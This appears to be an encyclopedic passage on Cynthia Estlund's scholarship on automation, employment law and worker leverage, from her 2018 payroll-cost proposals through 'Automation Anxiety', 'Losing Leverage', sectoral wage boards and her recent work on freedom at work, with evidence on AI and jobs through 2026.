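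Health insurance was her main example of a cost to move away from employers. Under the Affordable Care Act, a firm with at least 50 full-time workers must offer insurance to those who work 30 hours a week or more, or risk a penalty. That gives some firms a reason to stay small or cut hours. One study she cited estimated the resulting increase in involuntary part-time work at half a million to a million people, while others found little effect. She favored universal public insurance but did not want to dismantle the existing system until a replacement was ready.

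To supplement low pay, she would expand the Earned Income Tax Credit, which adds to low earners' incomes through the tax system, or add wage subsidies. She knew that many worker advocates would call this a subsidy for stingy employers. She shared the intuition that employers ought to pay, but thought that making them pay would be self-defeating once they could easily do without the workers.

Estlund thought the simplest way to raise the money was a higher and more progressive income tax. She also considered a tax on robots, which would be hard to define and which most economists expected to deter useful investment. Cutting the cost of labor had an advantage over such a tax because it would mainly discourage firms from buying machines just to save on labor, with less effect on machines that make products better or work safer.

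### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year. Her employer also pays $12,000 for her health insurance and $5,000 in other payroll costs, so she costs $57,000 in all. A machine that does the same job costs $50,000 a year to buy, run and maintain. The employer saves $7,000 a year by replacing her.

Now suppose the government takes over her insurance and pays for it out of income taxes. If her wage stays the same, she costs the firm $45,000, which is $5,000 less than the machine, so she keeps her job. But if the machine gets $2,000 cheaper every year, it will match her cost in two and a half years. Estlund expected this kind of reform mostly to delay job losses like hers.

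These numbers are made up, but the $12,000 is realistic. In a 2016 survey that Estlund cited, employers paid about $12,900 of the average $18,142 premium for family coverage.

### Do workers already pay for their benefits?

The example assumes that the worker's wage stays the same. Many economists would object, since they generally hold that workers pay for their own benefits through lower wages. On this view, the worker earns $40,000 because her employer also buys her insurance. Once the employer stops buying it, competition for workers should eventually raise her wage to $52,000. She then costs $57,000 again, and the firm buys the machine. The reform saves her job only if the firm, rather than the worker, was bearing more than $7,000 of the $12,000.

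Estlund acknowledged the objection but said the evidence on it was mixed. Her point holds best near the minimum wage, because an employer cannot lower a wage that is already at the legal floor. It may also hold for a while after a new mandate, since employers rarely cut current workers' pay and instead recover the cost gradually through smaller raises or lower starting pay. She added that employers may believe they bear the cost and act accordingly. This matters less, because a manager who adds up wages and benefits gets the same total regardless of who he thinks bears the cost.

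The argument is weaker for well-paid jobs with good insurance, where the insurance probably replaces wages. It is stronger for low-wage jobs with mandatory benefits, but low wages also make machines less attractive, as McKinsey found for hotels and restaurants. The overall effect on automation is therefore probably small, and Estlund called it incremental.

Her remedy does not depend on it, though. Public benefits would reach freelancers and contractors' employees, whom the present system often leaves out. And if workers do bear the cost of payroll taxes, that is another reason to replace those taxes, because they fall hardest on people with ordinary incomes. In 2018 the Social Security tax applied only to the first $128,400 of earnings.

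### Reception and open questions

In May 2018, the legal scholar Charlotte Alexander reviewed a January draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new work. In the review, "Uber, China, and Robots," she wrote that scholars usually describe technology as disrupting employment law, but Estlund had shown that employment law was also part of the reason firms adopted the technology. Alexander found the case compelling and the solutions practical. Jotwell reviews are meant to be favorable, however, and Alexander was a sympathetic reader. Estlund had cited her work on how firms restructure jobs to avoid legal duties, and thanked her in the published article.

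Estlund said little about how to get the plan enacted, leaving for later the strong opposition that universal health insurance and much higher taxes on the rich would face. She also mostly set aside unions and collective bargaining, which is surprising given her two decades of work on workers' voice. She mentioned that German workers have a right to negotiate with management over labor-saving technology and that American workers do not, but she did not ask whether they should have it.

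Estlund discussed job training, public jobs, income support and shorter hours only briefly, and thought a good policy would probably combine all four. Shorter hours appealed to her most as a vision of a future in which everyone works less and has enough income to live on. But cutting hours without cutting pay makes each hour of labor more expensive and gives firms another reason to automate, which posed a problem for her argument.

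## Automation Anxiety and the work since, 2019 to 2026

To address this problem, Estlund proposed that the public pay for much of workers' time off, so that shorter hours would not raise employers' costs. *Three Big Ideas for a Future of Less Work* (2019) made this proposal part of a wider plan, which she developed in her fourth book, *Automation Anxiety* (2021).

### Three big ideas

Both works are about what society should do if machines destroy more jobs than they create. Estlund wanted everyone to have an adequate income, more free time and, if they were able to work, a decent paid job. She had to defend the last goal because economists usually treat work as something people put up with for the pay, and plenty of workers would agree. She relied on her argument in *Working Together* that jobs bring together people who would otherwise never mix. She also had better evidence than in 2003.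 Sean Darling-Hammond and colleagues had found in 2019 that white people with at least one black coworker showed less racial bias, with strong signs that the contact was a cause.

She then measured three popular proposals against these aims. A universal basic income (UBI) large enough to live on would nearly abolish poverty. It would also let people quit bad jobs, which would force employers to treat workers better. But the poverty line in 2019 was just over $1,000 a month for a single person, and paying that to about 250 million American adults would cost some $3 trillion a year, before any savings on other programs. A smaller payment would cost less but would let few people quit. Estlund's deeper objection was that a UBI would pay some people to leave the workplace, using money that could create jobs for them, and she saw it as a last resort.

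If she had to choose, Estlund preferred a federal job guarantee, a government promise of a job to anyone who wants one, because it provides both income and work. But nobody can know in advance what it will cost. She examined a plan from the Levy Economics Institute, a research group at Bard College, to pay $15 an hour plus benefits, or about $18 in all. By her rough estimate, up to 70 million workers earned less than that, so their employers would have to match the offer or lose them. The institute assumed that nearly all would match it, and expected 12.6 to 17.4 million people to sign up. If a tenth of those 70 million jobs disappeared instead, another 7 million people would join, and if a quarter did, about 17 million would. Every job lost to a machine would add to the cost. Estlund also doubted that the government could find useful work to suit whoever applied.

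A shorter work week would share out the remaining jobs and give people more leisure, which a guarantee of full-time work would not. American unions fought for shorter hours for a century, and the average week in manufacturing fell from 68 hours in 1850 to 40 in 1950. Congress came close to passing a 30-hour week in 1933. After World War II, most unions pursued higher pay instead. Estlund described this change with some wistfulness in *Cynthia Estlund's "Automation Anxiety"* (2021), on the blog The Page 99 Test. But workers whose wages have stagnated cannot afford to lose hours, and a shorter week does not by itself raise their incomes.

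### Conserving, creating and spreading work

Estlund concluded that no single proposal would be enough, and argued for conserving, creating and spreading work. To conserve work, she wanted to take health insurance and similar costs off employers' payrolls, as she had proposed in 2018. To create it, she wanted the government to spend more on infrastructure, early education and community services. Unlike a job guarantee, which starts with whoever applies, this approach would start with the work that needed doing and then hire and train people for it.

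Her most detailed proposals were for spreading work. Workers would get paid vacations as well as family and medical leave, on the terms she had proposed for family leave in 2018. Employers would have to let almost any employee switch to part-time work for proportionally lower pay, and public money could make up the lost pay for parents of young children. Better pensions for low earners would let people retire earlier and free up jobs. She would consider a 30-hour week for everyone only if job losses mounted. To support incomes, she kept the public benefits and higher taxes on the rich from her 2018 plan and added more public support for higher education.

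Estlund thought the plan worth adopting even if automation never reduced the number of jobs. The United States lags behind nearly every rich country on paid leave, and it needs more child care and elder care than the market supplies. But this argument gives people who already opposed paid leave or higher taxes no new reason to change their minds. Fisk (2019), in *Work after the end of employment*, introduced the symposium in which the article appeared and thought its proposals "within reach of courts and legislatures." That was optimistic, since most of Estlund's proposals would require Congress to raise taxes.

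### Are the jobs disappearing?

When the book came out, employers were complaining that they could not find workers. Estlund told NYU Law that the effects of automation would build slowly beneath such ups and downs, and predicted "a gradual decline in the comparative advantages of human labor." Most economists still expected new jobs to replace the old ones. The historian Aaron Benanav, responding to automation forecasts in general, agreed that demand for labor was too low but blamed decades of slow economic growth.

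So far there is little sign that AI has caused a net loss of jobs. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief by Stanford economists that uses data into 2026, ranked workers by their occupations' exposure to AI. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points among the least exposed. Only 5 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

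Young workers may be an exception. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of early-career software developers and customer service agents had fallen since late 2022, while the number of older workers in those jobs held steady or grew. AI probably didn't start the decline, because it was still weak in 2022 and interest rates were rising. When the researchers controlled for other causes, the drop became notable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible explanation.

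These figures are evidence against a large loss of jobs by 2026, though Estlund did not predict one by then. A large loss could still come later, since only about 20 percent of firms in the Census survey used AI and the models are improving quickly. She seems to have misjudged who would be affected first. She worried most about people without higher education, but some of the clearest signs of trouble are among graduates looking for a first office job.

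In 2021 Estlund told NYU Law that machines were starting to handle some routine legal documents, but that most of its graduates would do work requiring judgment, creativity and persuasion that was "still far beyond the reach of machines." That claim has aged badly, because language models now draft contracts, summarize case law and write arguments for either side of a question. SIEPR cited an experiment in which young lawyers worked faster with an AI tool. Another reason she gave, that lawyers and judges have a large say in what they hand over to machines, has held up better. Partners will probably still sign the briefs, but they may need fewer associates to write them.

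### Is paid work worth saving?

Some writers on the left think Estlund has the wrong goal. The Nation's *Has Labor Become More or Less Powerful Over the Last Two Decades?* summarized their view that a job is simply a way to earn an income, and that losing jobs would be good news if people had the income anyway. Catalyst's *Post Work Socialism* (2022) quoted the political theorist Kathi Weeks, who hopes a basic income would "provoke visions of a life not so dependent" on wages.

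Estlund replied, as she had argued in *Working Together*, that people who choose their own company mostly choose others like themselves. She conceded that workers may find jobs rewarding only because society taught them to, and that this is almost impossible to disprove. Her argument shows that a diverse society needs places where different people have to cooperate. Many workplaces meet that need, but the argument does not cover jobs such as driving alone for an app.

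### Losing leverage

Estlund next turned to how automation affects people who keep their jobs. In *Losing Leverage* (2023), she argued that an employer's option to replace its workers reduces their labor market power even if it never replaces them. She used the term to mean the leverage that workers or employers have from how easily each can replace the other.

Suppose a worker asks for a $3,000 raise, and finding and training someone new would cost the firm $5,000. The firm should agree. But if a contractor or a computer program could take over her job at a cost of $1,000, the firm will refuse, and she may not dare to ask. Unemployment figures don't measure this effect because nobody has lost a job.

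Estlund offered this as a hypothesis because she lacked an economist's tools to test it. She cited Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in American wage structure over four decades to the relative wage declines of workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Their finding fits her hypothesis but does not isolate the effect she proposed, since machines that replace people also push down wages.

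Estlund now asked whether American workers should have a say over labor-saving technology, a question she had not raised in 2018. A unionized employer may have to bargain over a small change, such as new desktop computers, but not over one that alters "the scope and direction of the enterprise." The duty to bargain therefore tends not to apply when the most jobs are at stake, and most private-sector workers have no union. Estlund looked to two European institutions. One is a rule that employers must justify dismissals. The other is the works council, which the employer must consult, and on some matters reach agreement with, before it displaces workers.

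Economists long argued that such rules discourage hiring, because firms hesitate to take on people they cannot easily fire. Estlund answered with a study by Zoe Adams and colleagues at Cambridge, who compared 117 countries between 1990 and 2013. Stricter employment protection was associated with slightly lower unemployment in the long run and a larger share of national income for labor. Another study she cited found that adding protection raised employment where there was little protection and reduced employment where there was already a lot. The United States has very little, so it could probably add more without reducing employment.

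The case that works councils give workers power is weaker. Simon Jäger and colleagues found that giving workers a formal role in company decisions raised wages and job security slightly at most. They suggested the effect might be larger in the United States, where workers have fewer other protections.

This is in tension with Estlund's 2018 article, in which she wanted to make people cheaper to employ, because job security makes them more expensive. She recognized the problem, and cited the article when she warned that firms prevented from cutting costs in one way may find another that is worse for workers. She thought such effects were not inevitable, but that reformers should not ignore them.

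Her 2018 test for who should pay suggests a better answer, though she did not spell it out. Only the employer can refrain from firing someone unfairly, so that burden must fall on the employer, whereas the public can pay for health insurance. This makes the two positions consistent, but it does not show that they work well together. A firm that finds it hard to dismiss people can still automate by not replacing those who leave. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say that AI's effects show up more in combined roles and avoided hiring, and a rule against unfair dismissal does not help graduates who are never hired. The Cambridge data also end in 2013, before machines could do much of the work now at risk.

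### Standards for a whole industry

If most workers have little leverage, they need another way to raise their pay. In a series of OnLabor posts, Estlund supported boards of worker representatives, employer representatives and public officials that would set minimum standards for a single industry. She called this sectoral co-regulation, and it extends the idea she had applied to single firms in *Regoverning the Workplace* to whole industries.

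The boards rely on political power, which workers still have in some states. Federal law blocks state labor law reforms, an obstacle she had described in "The Ossification of American Labor Law," but states can still set higher minimum standards through the boards. A board can require more than the general minimum wage where an industry can afford it, which stops firms in that industry from undercutting each other by paying less.

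It is less obvious why a fast-food worker should have a higher minimum wage than a worker in the shop next door. Estlund answered that collective bargaining was supposed to give workers a share of what their own industry could pay, and that a board can partly do this too. She admitted that workers who get a raise from a board may see less reason to join a union, but she thought the risk was worth taking for people unions were not reaching.

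Her main example was California's FAST Act of 2022, which created a council to set pay and conditions at large fast-food chains. Restaurant companies gathered enough signatures to suspend the law until a referendum. In 2023 the companies and the unions made a deal, and the legislature replaced the act. Chains with at least 60 locations nationwide had to pay $20 an hour from April 2024, when the state minimum was $16. A new council could raise that wage by at most 3.5 percent a year.

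The fast-food workers got a large raise, but it came from a legislative deal made before the new council began work. The raise is therefore better evidence of their political strength than of what a seat on a board adds. Estlund thought fast-food restaurants could sustain higher wages because they serve local customers and so cannot move somewhere cheaper. But they can still install ordering screens, and she had warned in 2018 that large minimum wage increases encourage this kind of automation.

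### Freedom at work

In "Rethinking Autocracy at Work," her 2018 *Harvard Law Review* essay on Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government*, Estlund had already suggested moving workers' voice up to the industry level or into politics. But she wondered who would demand this once unions had declined. Sachs, a Harvard labor law professor, quoted her warning that as firms replace long-term employees with suppliers or robots, "rights and voice within the workplace might matter much less." A stronger safety net and public job creation might then matter more.

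She returned to the subject with the British labor law scholar Alan Bogg in Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025). They described the unions of the mid-twentieth century as part of an implicit bargain in which workers accepted some subordination in exchange for security and respect. That bargain has broken down as unions have declined, and some people now take orders from an algorithm and have no workplace. Estlund and Bogg did not think repairing the institutions of the 1930s would be enough, but they wanted to keep the right to contest an employer's power, including by striking. They warned that workers without fair ways to pursue their interests may rally to leaders who care less about democracy than unions did.

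The two are writing a book that applies the idea of freedom as non-domination to the law of work. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the idea's best-known defender. On his view, a person is unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with her, even if he never uses it, whereas on a more common view, she is free as long as nobody interferes. An employee whose kindly boss could fire her for any reason is unfree in Pettit's sense, because she has to stay on his good side. Requiring the boss to have good cause would make her freer even if he never meant to fire her.

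This fits well with *Losing Leverage*, where the harm also comes from a power the employer may never use. It fits less well with Estlund's case against a UBI. She granted in 2019 that people who can afford to quit are less at their employer's mercy, which is much of what non-domination requires. But she also thought work brings different people together partly because they cannot easily quit. She and Bogg will have to decide how much of that compulsion a free society should keep.
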